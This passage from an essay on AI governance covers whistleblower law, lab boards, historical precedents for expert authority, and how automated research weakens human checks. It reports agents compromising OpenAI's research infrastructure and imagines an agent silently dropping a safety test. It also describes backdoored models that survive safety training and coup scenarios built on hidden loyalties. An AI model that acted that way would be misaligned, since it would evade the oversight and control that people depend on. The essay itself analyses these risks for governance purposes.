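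SB 53 doesn't protect outside evaluators or contractors, although companies often hire contractors to test models. Legislators removed contractors from the bill, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Employees are protected only if they report to certain people. The text on FindLaw lists the attorney general, federal authorities, supervisors, and colleagues with the authority to investigate or correct the problem. It doesn't list journalists or evaluators such as METR, so an employee in Korbak's position could not rely on SB 53 for protection if they spoke only to METR.

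Even a report to the right person may achieve little. LawAI notes that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene if the company has not broken the law. The state's penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation. A company must have more than $500 million in annual revenue to count as large, and $10,000 is 0.002 percent of that threshold. A lawsuit by the employee could cost the company more but may take years.

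Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect employees nationwide who report a substantial and specific danger, without California's threshold of 50 casualties. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed a nearly identical amendment to the annual defence bill, which would also cover contractors. Both measures would stop companies from using employment contracts to force whistleblower disputes into private arbitration, where the public might never hear of them. Both were still proposals in August.

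### Whether scarce researchers are the best check

The Brookings essay described earlier calls AI workers society's first and last line of defence. They are scarce, understand the technology and can act faster than a legislature. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives must take safety seriously to keep their best researchers. This is a strong argument for listening to researchers, but a weaker one for relying on them.

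The researchers with the most leverage usually also have the most money at stake. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after journalists reported on the agreement. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic two months before his equity would have vested, according to *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* (Kanchwala, 2026). Both spoke out despite the money at stake, but they are famous partly because most people don't do what they did. Anthropic and OpenAI are both preparing to sell shares to the public, which gives their staff another reason to avoid a scandal. Once researchers can sell their shares, some may feel freer to speak.

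Powerful employees can weaken a check on management as well as act as one. The most dramatic use of their leverage came in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless he returned. Many may sincerely have thought the board was wrong, but his dismissal had also put in doubt a deal in which they were about to sell some of their shares at a high price.

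Researchers also tend to share their employer's outlook. People who think nobody should build frontier AI seldom join a lab that builds it, and those who come to think so often leave. Hubinger personally put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent, yet still works at Anthropic. That may be a reasonable choice if he thinks he can reduce the risk from inside. But because of who joins and who leaves, the people best placed to object have mostly accepted an argument for continuing that outsiders might not accept.

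Leaks can inform the public when internal objections fail, but they make it harder for employees to object. On 1 September The Information published an article about a technique in Astra that reportedly made the model harder to monitor. Korbak and colleagues denied being the source and said the article had undermined their work on an agreement between companies to avoid such techniques. A company that fears leaks will also let fewer employees see sensitive plans, as Groves did during the war, and employees can't object to plans they haven't seen. A protected route to a regulator would be safer than a leak, if the regulator could act on the problem.

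Finally, a company can usually replace one researcher, even if doing so is expensive. The Brookings essay acknowledges that researchers who resign are replaced, often by people with similar ideas. It suggests that employees could have more effect together, for example by electing a board member or forming a works council, an elected body of employees that management must consult. Either would let researchers press an objection without resigning. But the voters would be the same employees, with the same shares and much the same outlook, so the company would still need outside evaluators.

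## Getting authority from people who are not experts

Employees can press a company to change its plans, but nobody outside the company chose them to decide anything. Geneticists, embryologists and central bankers have all had to get authority from people who knew far less about their work.

### Consent, procedure and results

People can have good reason to accept a decision they dislike if those affected agreed to it, directly or through representatives they can remove. They can also have good reason if the procedure was fair, meaning that impartial deciders heard those affected, followed known rules, gave reasons and allowed appeals. A third possible reason is that the decision produces good results.

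A decision can have one of these grounds without the others. In April 2026 Anthropic declined to release its most capable model and offered it to about 50 vetted partners instead. In *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us*, Stanger (2026) concedes that this may well have been responsible, but objects that a single private firm decided it without public deliberation. If withholding the model kept it from criminals, the decision had a good result without consent or a fair public procedure. If voters had instead approved the release after a campaign of false claims, and criminals had then used the model, the decision would have had consent but neither a good result nor a fair procedure. A court that convicts an innocent person after a fair trial has followed a fair procedure, but the result is bad and the defendant never agreed to be judged.

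Good results are the hardest justification for authority to use before a decision, because nobody knows the results yet. Experts who claim authority because they expect good results are asking people to trust their judgment. That is reasonable if the experts have made many similar decisions and outsiders can check how they turned out. Frontier labs have made few comparable decisions, and each new model differs from the last.

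### The Cambridge citizens' board

In 1976 Harvard planned to build a laboratory for recombinant DNA research, in which scientists join DNA from different organisms. Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, distrusted Harvard and called public hearings. Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reports that in July the city council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on experiments that needed the two strictest levels of physical containment, P3 and P4. The council also set up a board to advise it.

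James Sullivan, the city manager, chose residents from different parts of the city as members. His letter to the council for the City of Cambridge (1976) explains why he rejected two obvious alternatives. A mixture of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens would have split into two camps, each trying to win over the people in the middle. A panel of scientists would have been no better, because scientists were the ones who disagreed, and it would have been hard to find any who understood the subject but had no fixed view.

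The panel that reported had eight members, including its chair, Daniel Hayes, a businessman and former mayor. Others included a nun who worked at a Catholic hospital, a structural engineer, a former city councillor, a public health nurse and a scholar of urban policy. None had done biological research, according to Cambridge Day, but one was a doctor certified in infectious diseases, a speciality few people at Asilomar had. The panel could hire consultants and ask the universities for laboratory plans, but its findings were only advice. Sullivan also limited its question to whether research at the P3 level might harm public health in the city.

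The members heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people over about four months and deliberated for another 25 hours, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*. They concluded unanimously that the research could go ahead under rules slightly stricter than the NIH's. On 7 February 1977 the council voted 9 to 0 to make almost all of their recommendations law, with support even from Vellucci, who had wanted a ban.

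The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) made the NIH guidelines binding on everyone in the city, including private companies, which the NIH could not bind. It required every P3 experiment to use a bacterium weakened to at least the EK2 standard. Laboratories had to train their staff, test their organisms for antibiotic resistance, try to detect whether bacteria had colonised their workers' guts, and report unusual illnesses. A new city committee reviewed proposals and inspected laboratories. A violation could cost $200 a day, and the city's health commissioner could close the laboratory.

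The ordinance also banned anything the NIH considered more hazardous than P3 work with an EK2 strain. That ruled out cloning random pieces of human DNA, which the NIH allowed elsewhere under stricter containment. In 1978 a Harvard team led by Walter Gilbert went to a high-security laboratory in England to try to clone the human insulin gene.

Scientists on both sides praised the board. In *DNA, Eventually*, Dalton quotes George Wald, a Nobel laureate who opposed the research, as saying that the board "exercised sober judgement". Matthew Meselson, who supported the research, had one reservation, which was that the extra rule on weakened bacteria was too strict and better suited to P4 experiments. Later evidence that the danger was small suggests he was right, but the rule restricted research far less than a ban would have. The seven-month moratorium had little effect on Harvard, because its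 new laboratory wasn't ready, but it delayed work at MIT.

The Cambridge decision did well on all three grounds. Elected councillors made it, the board heard both sides, and the research continued safely. Its weakness was that people in the next town had no vote, even though an escaped germ could have reached them too. This problem is much larger for AI, because a model can affect people in almost every country.

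### The Warnock committee and the 14-day limit

Britain faced a harder question after the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation was born there in 1978. Scientists could now study human embryos outside the body. Some people regarded this as experimenting on a human being, and no measurement could settle whether they were right.

In 1982 the British government appointed a committee of 16 under the philosopher Mary Warnock. It included doctors, lawyers, social workers, a theologian and an embryologist, Anne McLaren. Two years later the committee recommended allowing research under licence on embryos up to 14 days old. At about that point the primitive streak appears, the first visible sign of the body's axis, and the embryo can no longer normally split into twins. Warnock also valued the 14-day limit because it was easy to enforce, since people could count the days without agreeing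 on when an individual life begins.

Three members of the committee opposed all research on embryos, four others opposed creating embryos for research, and the report printed their dissents. In 1985 a bill to ban the research won a large majority in an early vote in the House of Commons but ran out of time. While Parliament argued, two professional bodies set up a voluntary licensing authority, which inspected laboratories and showed that licensing could work. In 1990 members of Parliament, voting freely and not on party lines, supported the research by 364 to 193, and the 14-day limit became law. Breaking it is punishable by up to ten years in prison.

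The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, which grants the licences, must have a chair and deputy chair who are neither doctors nor embryo researchers. Doctors and embryo researchers must make up at least a third but less than half of the other members. The authority therefore always has expert members, but they can't outvote everyone else.

People who believe an embryo has a right to life did not get what they wanted, and many still think the law is wrong. But they had representatives on the committee and in Parliament, their objections are on record, and they can campaign to change the law. That gives them some reason to accept that Parliament made the decision properly.

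The limit was also easy for scientists to accept, because for decades they couldn't keep embryos alive for 14 days. In 2016 two teams came close, and many researchers began asking for more time. The licensing authority proposed a 28-day limit in 2024, but only Parliament can change it. Requiring Parliament's approval is slow, but it prevents researchers from moving a limit just when it begins to restrict them, whereas a frontier lab can rewrite its own capability thresholds at any time.

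### What central bankers must explain

Parliament could set an age limit for embryo research in law, but it couldn't sensibly set interest rates years ahead. Legislators usually let central bankers set rates because politicians are tempted to cut them before an election, even if this causes inflation later. This gives a few unelected economists power over mortgages and jobs.

Britain limits that power by separating the goal from the means. The government sets the Bank of England an inflation target, currently 2 percent, and the nine members of the Monetary Policy Committee vote on the interest rate needed to meet it. The bank publishes the minutes and each member's vote along with the decision. Members testify before a committee of Parliament. If inflation misses the target by more than one percentage point, the governor must write an open letter explaining why and saying what the bank will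 do. In extreme circumstances the government can take back control of interest rates for a limited time, though it has never done so.

These rules don't guarantee good results. British inflation reached 11.1 percent in October 2022, more than five times the target. The governor wrote a series of letters, but he kept his job. Still, everyone could see how far inflation was from the target and which members had voted earlier for higher rates. The mandate is looser in the United States, where Congress told the Federal Reserve to pursue maximum employment, stable prices and moderate long-term interest rates. These goals can conflict, and a looser mandate gives the experts more say over the goal as well as the means.

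AI companies could easily copy some of what central banks do. OpenAI, for example, could publish how each member of its Safety Advisory Group voted on a model and what the chief executive then decided. But safety has no equivalent of the inflation rate, a single number that outsiders can use to judge the deciders. Nobody can recall published model weights either, whereas a central bank can change a bad interest rate at its next meeting, even if it can't undo the harm already done. Legislators should therefore give labs less discretion than central banks have, especially over irreversible decisions.

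### Who chose the questions at Asilomar

The biologists who met at Asilomar in 1975 had no mandate. They chose the participants and confined the discussion of risk to questions of laboratory safety. Some scientists who opposed the research stayed away and sent an open letter accusing the molecular biologists of making a decision that belonged to the public.

Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*, trace the same criticism through later scholarship. The critics argue that scientists decided in advance what counted as a problem by restricting the meeting to technical experts and technical risks. Outsiders could respond to the scientists' proposals but not ask whether society wanted the technology, who should own it or what it should be for. Ben Hurlbut, a scholar of science and democracy, argues that technologies should follow a shared idea of the public good, not only the views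 of people who stand to profit from them.

Paul Berg, who organised the meeting, took nearly the opposite view. He thought it had succeeded because participants kept to plausible risks that technical experts could do something about. He was probably right that they couldn't have agreed on genetic engineering in general in four days. Warnock's committee took on a broad moral question, and Britain didn't pass a law until eight years after the committee was appointed.

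But the agreement at Asilomar didn't settle the matter for anyone else, and years of political conflict followed. Much of that conflict was about safety, the one subject the scientists had discussed at length, so a broader agenda might not have prevented it. The Cambridge board also considered only safety, yet its conclusion satisfied an angry city within months, probably because an elected council had set up the board and residents did the judging. The people affected by a decision seem to accept a narrow question more easily when they or their representatives choose it.

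Many of Asilomar's original organisers attended a meeting about its legacy in 2000. Participants agreed that the format would no longer work for biotechnology, because opinion had become polarised and commercial interests had undermined scientists' claim to govern themselves. Both conditions apply to AI today. Frontier labs also choose which questions to address. OpenAI's framework, for example, has no threshold for job losses or for how much power a few companies should hold.

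### Boards and trusts at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic have each given a body with a public mission the right to choose company directors. Both companies are public benefit corporations, so their directors may weigh a public purpose against profit. But Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* points out that this status doesn't make directors accountable to the public or give them a reason to put its interests first.

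OpenAI took its present form in October 2025. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) explains that the non-profit OpenAI Foundation holds 26 percent of the company's equity but can appoint and remove every director. An agreement with California's attorney general also lets the foundation's Safety and Security Committee require changes to safety procedures and halt a model's release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. This is a much stronger check than the internal advisory group, which can't block anything. But the committee's explicit power to halt work applies to releases, and some of the greatest dangers now arise during training.

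Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that it was hard for them not to be "dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI has partly addressed this. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the foundation's board, and Paul Christiano, who joined the foundation's board in September 2026, attends the company's board meetings without a vote.

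Legal power may not be enough to enforce a decision. OpenAI's board had the right to dismiss Altman in 2023, but pressure from employees and investors brought him back within four days, and most of the directors who had removed him left. An independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to safety concerns. A safety committee that tried to halt a profitable model would probably face similar pressure, and it would withstand that pressure better if it had already published its reasons and had the attorney general's support.

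Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect four of the seven directors. The seven founders together hold 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters, which lets them elect the other three. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a translation of a Wall Street Journal article, reports that the trust can also block important decisions but that Anthropic has not disclosed the terms that govern it.

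The trust's majority is weaker than it looks. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that one of the trust's four board seats was vacant in early October, so the trust had chosen only three of the six sitting directors, and the chief executive could break ties. The board's nominating committee can also reject the trust's candidate for one designated seat and let employees decide by a vote, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026). That committee includes Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the chief executive's sister. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story, notes that stock exchange rules would normally require an independent committee. Anthropic is exempt because the trust's power makes it a "controlled company", so a member of management can sit on the committee that reviews the trust's candidate.

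The trustees are distinguished people with no financial stake in the company. In October they were Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global health organisation; Richard Fontaine, a national security expert; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist. But Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that a fifth trustee, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, left in August to become an Anthropic executive. A trustee who might want a job at the company has a reason not to annoy it. A waiting period like the one for bank examiners would reduce this problem.

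Both structures may usefully protect a cautious chief executive from impatient investors, but they give the wider public no say. The founders helped choose Anthropic's first trustees, and the trustees now choose their own successors. Kevin Frazier, a law professor, called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He also hadn't seen any explicit rule requiring Anthropic's board to decide whether to release a dangerous model. When Bernanke ran the Federal Reserve, it published each member's vote on interest rates on the day of the vote. Anthropic's trustees could at least publish their governing agreement, their votes and their reasons.

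### Rating the labs' voluntary commitments

In April 2026 Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compared six arrangements for governing risky technology, including American regulation of medical devices, the European AI Act and the voluntary commitments of frontier labs. Rost rated each as strong, adequate, strained or failing on six dimensions. The labs' commitments did worst:

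| Dimension | What it requires | Rating of labs' commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Public reasons that those affected could accept | Failing |
| Accountability | Deciders must explain themselves to a body that can penalise them | Failing |
| Corrigibility | Someone can correct or shut down the AI system | Strained |
| Non-domination | Those affected can challenge and overturn decisions | Failing |
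| Subsidiarity | The lowest level that can do the job holds the power | Strained |
| Resilience | One failure doesn't bring down the whole arrangement | Failing |

Medical device regulation, by contrast, was strong on accountability and corrigibility, adequate on three dimensions and strained only on resilience.

The rating on non-domination is the best supported, because people outside a lab have almost no way to overturn its decisions, however considerate it is. The rating on legitimacy is less secure. Rost defined legitimacy by the reasons a lab gives but failed the labs mainly because nobody had democratically authorised them. Labs do publish reasons, sometimes at great length, but they lack consent, which is a different fault with a different remedy. The rating on accountability is also dated. Rost wrote that the labs relied solely on self-reporting, but outside evaluators had already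 begun reviewing some of those reports and have since gained much more access, though they still can't penalise anyone.

Rost made all the ratings alone and presents them as hypotheses for others to test. With only six cases, Rost also couldn't tell whether the labs scored badly because their models were so capable or because their commitments were voluntary. The second explanation is more hopeful, since legislators can make a commitment compulsory.

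### The government's power over releases

The American government began using such power in 2026. On 2 June President Trump signed an order creating a voluntary framework under which companies give the government up to 30 days of access to the most capable models before release. According to Stanger, the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models the framework covers. Officials privately sent the detailed rules to a few companies in August and do not intend to publish them.

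The framework soon looked less voluntary. Lawfare, a website on national security law, reported in October 2026 that on 12 June the Commerce Department had used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's analysis called the result a licensing system in practice, although the order disclaims any licensing requirement.

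The government has a better claim to public consent than any lab, because voters elected the president and Congress wrote the export laws. But its procedure is much weaker. A company can't be sure which results would get a model withdrawn, and the public can't judge whether 19 days without the two models made anyone safer. Officials have good reason to keep the test questions secret, since companies could train their models to pass and attackers could learn where the models are dangerous. They could still publish who decides, what standard they apply, how long a withdrawal can last and how a company can appeal. Britain's embryo authority handles confidential research under published rules.

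Another approach is the industry-funded American standards body that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed in July. Labs would submit models to it for testing, and passing would eventually become a condition of release. The body would follow the example of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which polices American stockbrokers. Stanger doubts that a company can create its own overseer. She cites Facebook's Oversight Board, which the company set up in 2020 to rule on difficult content decisions. In January 2025 the company rewrote its speech rules without consulting the board. The comparison is only partly fair, because Facebook could ignore its board, while stockbrokers must by law submit to their regulator, whose rules a government agency approves. An AI standards body with similar legal backing could be much stronger than the Oversight Board, as long as the labs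 didn't control its appointments.

### Proposals for public deliberation

Some political theorists want the public to take part directly. Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* proposes three tiers of participation. First, AI models would interview very many people about what they want from AI and what it should never do, then draft a global statement within months. People would then discuss the draft online. Finally, citizens' assemblies in many countries would lead to a global assembly that could approve, change or replace the draft.

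Companies have already tried parts of this. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to suggest principles for a model, and a model trained on them was less biased in some areas than the standard one. Meta brought together nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries to discuss bullying in virtual reality. But the companies were free to ignore what the public told them, and a small team at Anthropic, advised by some outside experts, wrote the principles the company published for its model Claude in January 2026.

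Landemore's plan would rely on the same companies, because only they can reach so many people quickly. She acknowledges that their users don't represent humanity and that their models have unusual values, which could distort the summary. She answers that early democratic constitutions also excluded most people and later generations corrected them. This supports treating the first draft as provisional, but those corrections often took more than a century, and AI companies may make irreversible decisions much sooner than that.

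A more convincing example comes from Taiwan, where in 2024 the government used text messages to recruit 447 people who matched the population and asked them how platforms should deal with fraudulent deepfake advertisements. Many first wanted to force platforms to reveal how their algorithms worked, but support fell by 27.5 percentage points after they discussed the drawbacks. An opinion poll would have recorded only their first reaction. Nearly nine in ten supported making platforms detect and label AI-generated content. Within months Taiwan passed a law that drew on the discussion.

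The Taiwanese and Cambridge panels both answered a specific question for a government that could act on the answer. A global statement about the purpose of AI would be much harder to apply to a training run. A legislature could instead ask a panel a narrower question, such as how strong the evidence of safety should be before a company trains a model that might escape its control. The panel's answer would help shape a law.

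### Whether lay people can judge such decisions

Many experts would object that the public doesn't understand AI well enough to govern it. The argument has four premises:

1. Judging a training run requires technical knowledge that lay people lack.
2. They can't learn enough to judge it, even with help.
3. Experts do have the necessary knowledge.
4. Whoever knows most about a decision should make it.

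Lay people clearly lack the technical knowledge at the start. Few could explain how reinforcement learning works, let alone check the monitoring of a training run.

Whether lay members can learn enough depends on the task. The Cambridge members couldn't have designed an experiment, but they could question people who did and find out where those people disagreed. Barke (2005), in *Balancing Uncertain Risks and Benefits in Human Subjects Research*, describes how committees that approve medical research on human subjects also combine lay members with experts. The Cambridge board's 100 hours of hearings and deliberation would fill two and a half working weeks. OpenAI took more than three weeks to decide whether Astra had reached its Critical threshold, so a panel need not be too slow, though members would also need time to read.

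Lay members may well believe whoever speaks best. The scientists who favoured the research in Cambridge reportedly had the more polished case, but they also had better data, so we can't tell which persuaded the board. AI companies can afford excellent presenters, so a panel would need its own advisers and the power to demand internal documents.

Experts have less of the relevant knowledge than the argument assumes. They understand the models far better than the public does, but they have no reliable way to calculate the chance of a catastrophe, and they disagree widely about it. So nobody can settle the question just by asking an expert, though that doesn't make a layperson's guess as good as an expert's.

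The weakest premise is that knowledge gives someone the right to decide. A surgeon knows more than a patient about an operation, but the patient decides whether to have it. The philosopher David Estlund argues in *Democratic Authority* (2008) that being right about what to do doesn't make someone the boss of others. Suppose everyone accepts that a training run has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster and a good chance of speeding up cures. Whether to go ahead still depends on how people weigh the disaster against the cures, and AI researchers have no special skill at that.

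So the argument supports letting experts estimate risks and carry out technical rules, but it doesn't justify letting them decide how much risk everyone else should bear. Lay panels would still be a poor way to handle an urgent alarm. They and elected legislators are more useful for setting limits in advance, which experts then apply, as experts already do when they regulate the use of embryos and set interest rates.

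### When researchers overrule the people in charge

Suppose a chief executive orders a training run that the researchers assigned to it think is too dangerous. They don't need public authority to refuse, since nobody has a right to their labour, and they can also report their concerns to a regulator. But if they secretly changed the training so that the run failed, they would be making the decision for everyone, without consent or a procedure, and others couldn't correct them if they were wrong.

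An executive's lack of a public mandate does not give researchers the authority to overrule that executive. The employees who brought Altman back in 2023 defeated a board that had the formal right to dismiss him. They may have been right that the dismissal was a mistake, but the public had no more say in his return than in his removal. Researchers have a stronger claim to authority when they enforce a rule that others made, for example by refusing to start a run until the company completes a test that its published policy requires.

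Overruling public officials is harder to justify, because their authority usually comes from an election and a law. If the government orders a model to be withdrawn, researchers who think the order is foolish can criticise it, resign or support a challenge in court. Keeping the model running in secret would put their judgment above a process that also represents people who disagree with them. However, researchers may rightly refuse to carry out an order that is unlawful or is designed to stop courts or voters from correcting the government, and they should refuse openly if they can.

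It also matters whether the researchers are stopping something or starting it. A two-week halt usually leaves the decision open for someone with better authority, while publishing a model's weights means no one can decide otherwise later. But even a day's halt could hurt people if the model is repairing a hospital's software during a cyberattack.

Researchers considering using their leverage could ask whether they would accept colleagues who disagree with them having the same power. Some researchers believe that delaying AI causes deaths by delaying cures, and they could use the same leverage to force a release. Anyone who would object to that has a good reason to seek a rule that binds both groups, even if they sometimes lose an argument in which they were right.

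## How the checks change when AI systems do the research

Refusal, dissent and outside review all depend on the people who do the research, because they can decline to do it, notice when it goes wrong and tell others. Researchers have leverage only while their company needs them, and AI agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as a code editor, now do a growing share of the work.

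### How much of the research agents do

In the November part of *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI looked at tasks that researchers had given to agents and that would take a person two to four hours. It estimated that agents completed 46 percent of them without help in October, up from 23 percent in March. Success varied greatly with the kind of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported that agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks monitoring training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model.

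For its September estimates, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether an agent had succeeded at a task and how long a person would have needed, and left out tasks with an unclear outcome. The success rate also depends on which tasks researchers give to agents. Researchers probably hold back tasks they expect an agent to fail, which raises the rate, and assign harder work as agents improve, which lowers it. The rate counts every task equally, although a bad choice of research direction can waste months. High-level planning was still a minimal part of what agents produced in August, and more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed a person to step in at least once.

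METR avoids the selection problem by giving every model the same tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR estimates it. METR times skilled people on each task, runs the agent on it six times, and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, a rate of about tenfold a year.

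A 27-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can replace an employee for three days. METR timed people who were new to each task, which employees usually aren't, and most tasks had answers that a computer could check. In November, METR also tested models on work that requires judgment. It asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

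The trend is also more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation of the analysis. But errors in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, which could put a 27-hour horizon anywhere between 12 and 62 hours. Fithian (2026) calculated in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that a tenfold increase from three minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than a tenfold increase from 30 minutes to five hours.

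Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that forecasts based on METR's time-horizon measure exceed what companies see in practice. At 80 percent reliability, the forecast horizons were 33 times as long as the one Naam derived from OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as Google's. This gap is a good reason not to treat a time horizon as a forecast of when AI will replace researchers. But OpenAI's own success rate doubled in seven months, so progress on real research is also fast.

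A third measure is how quickly a company's models improve. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's 11-week assessment at Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR also said that much of the evidence Anthropic had redacted was open to several interpretations.

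Counting code gives a much larger and less useful number. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers shipped eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. If coding took 60 percent of a researcher's time and became eight times as fast, the researcher's total work would take 47.5 percent as long, so output would rise by a factor of about 2.1. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, got a factor of more than two from each of several economic models, assuming that the new code was as good as the old, though some colleagues disagreed.

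### What happens to refusal and dissent

OpenAI's employees could bring Sam Altman back in 2023 because the company could hardly have continued without them. If agents could keep the research going, a walkout would be much less of a threat. For now, people still have to choose the research and correct mistakes, and automation may even make some researchers harder to replace. Until June 2026, agents at OpenAI's research organisation worked fewer hours than its people did. By mid-August they worked 3.1 days for every day of human work. A researcher who directs many agents well can therefore delay more work by leaving than one who writes all their own code. But fewer researchers have that power, and the company keeps the agents when they leave.

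Automation may replace the people who monitor training runs before it replaces the people who design models. OpenAI's agents did best at monitoring training runs, and the people who do this work are often the first to see a model misbehave. A company could save money by giving the job to agents, but it could also lose employees who might have objected.

Using AI systems for research also reduces the number of people who need to know about a decision. Suppose a dangerous project needs 40 people, and each independently has a 5 percent chance of reporting it to someone who could stop it. The chance of at least one report is 87 percent. If AI agents do most of the work and only four people know, the chance falls to 19 percent.

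People at OpenAI already seem to ask each other for less help. Researchers used to bring failed experiments to colleagues at regular office hours, but attendance fell in 2026 and one team stopped holding them. Posts in one of the main technical help channels also fell. This is probably good for productivity, but colleagues who help with an experiment also learn what it is for. Agents can leave a more complete record than conversations do, though. Automation could therefore make secret work harder to hide if an independent reviewer can read the records, but it will make such work easier to hide if only the project's managers can.

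### Decisions that people miss or reach too late

A committee that meets once a month sees twice as much change between meetings if research moves twice as fast. It could meet more often, but some of its evidence takes a fixed amount of time to collect. It would be better for the committee to meet whenever models had improved by a set amount, even if the last meeting was only a week earlier.

Some choices never reach a committee or even a researcher. Anthropic's agents can now delegate hours of work to other agents. A researcher might ask an agent to make training faster, and that agent might give part of the job to a second agent, which removes a slow safety test. The researcher would see only that training had become faster. Agents have also interfered with the systems they work on. On 20 July, OpenAI shut down the service that ran its training environments after discovering that agents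 had compromised its research infrastructure. It later restored the service with much tighter restrictions.

AI may also speed up building models more than checking them. Reinforcement learning needs a score, so it is much harder to use where success is unclear or slow to confirm, such as in deciding whether an evaluation covers the right dangers. OpenAI replies that an automated researcher could also do safety research. It could help with the parts a computer can score, such as looking for security flaws, but METR's failed experiment with AI-designed evaluations suggests that people will remain the bottleneck for much of the rest.

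### Whether a small group could seize power

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar carry the loss of staff cooperation much further in *AI-Enabled Coups*, which 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* summarises. They argue that AI could let a small group take over a country or more. The argument has five main premises:

1. Seizing and keeping power has so far needed the cooperation of many people, such as soldiers and officials.
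2. Because those people could refuse, some attempts failed and others never began.
3. AI systems could become able to do most of those people's work.
4. A small group could get enough of these systems to obey it.
5. Someone in that position might try.

The group could be the leaders of an AI company, who might build a hidden loyalty to themselves into models that businesses and governments then adopt. It could also be officers with military robots that never mutiny, or an elected government that uses AI to watch and suppress its opponents. Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic have trained models to behave badly in response to a hidden trigger, and the behaviour survived later safety training. Their experiment suggests that a developer could hide a loyalty in a model, though they weren't studying coups.

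The history is less simple than the first two premises suggest. Many coups have succeeded because soldiers obeyed, and many people have worked willingly for dictators. The need for human cooperation is therefore an unreliable safeguard. Losing it would still matter, because plotters who depend on other people have to guess beforehand who will refuse.

AI systems can't yet do most of the necessary work. They fail at many ordinary research tasks, and running a country also takes physical force. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Davidson expects AI to fully automate AI research sooner than he had thought. But he is uncertain whether progress would then keep accelerating, because a shortage of chips could still slow experiments.

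Rivals are another obstacle to a takeover, because several companies have models of similar strength and one company's leaders would face opponents with nearly equal AI. This is a strong objection to the idea that a company only a few months ahead could take over, but it is weaker for a government or an army, which may control all the AI systems that matter inside its own institutions.

The premise about obedience is the hardest to judge. Developers can't yet make models reliably follow their intentions, so people plotting a coup couldn't fully rely on them. Developers can also train models to refuse to help with a coup, and such a model might refuse more consistently than a frightened soldier would. But the people who control training can remove that refusal, and some companies have "helpful-only" versions that follow any instruction. The safeguard therefore depends on how good the rules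 are about who may alter a model or use an unrestricted version.

For these reasons, the argument is a poor forecast, but it still justifies inexpensive precautions. Companies can log every use of a helpful-only model, require two people to approve access, and let outsiders test models for hidden loyalties. 80,000 Hours also suggests sharing powerful AI among more groups so that no one has a monopoly, but it concedes that more people could then misuse it.

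### Anthropic's 14-day wait

On 30 November Anthropic announced a rule meant to slow the use of AI to build AI. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future models, and the wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The aim is to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors without people taking part. Radar Digital's *Anthropic delays AI training and proposes speed limit* (2026) describes the wait as an experiment that applies to research that expands AI's capabilities. The rule is separate from Anthropic's decision to delay pretraining its next model. Amodei also wants speed limits in law, and Gangwar's *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (2026) gives the proposed length as 60 to 90 days.

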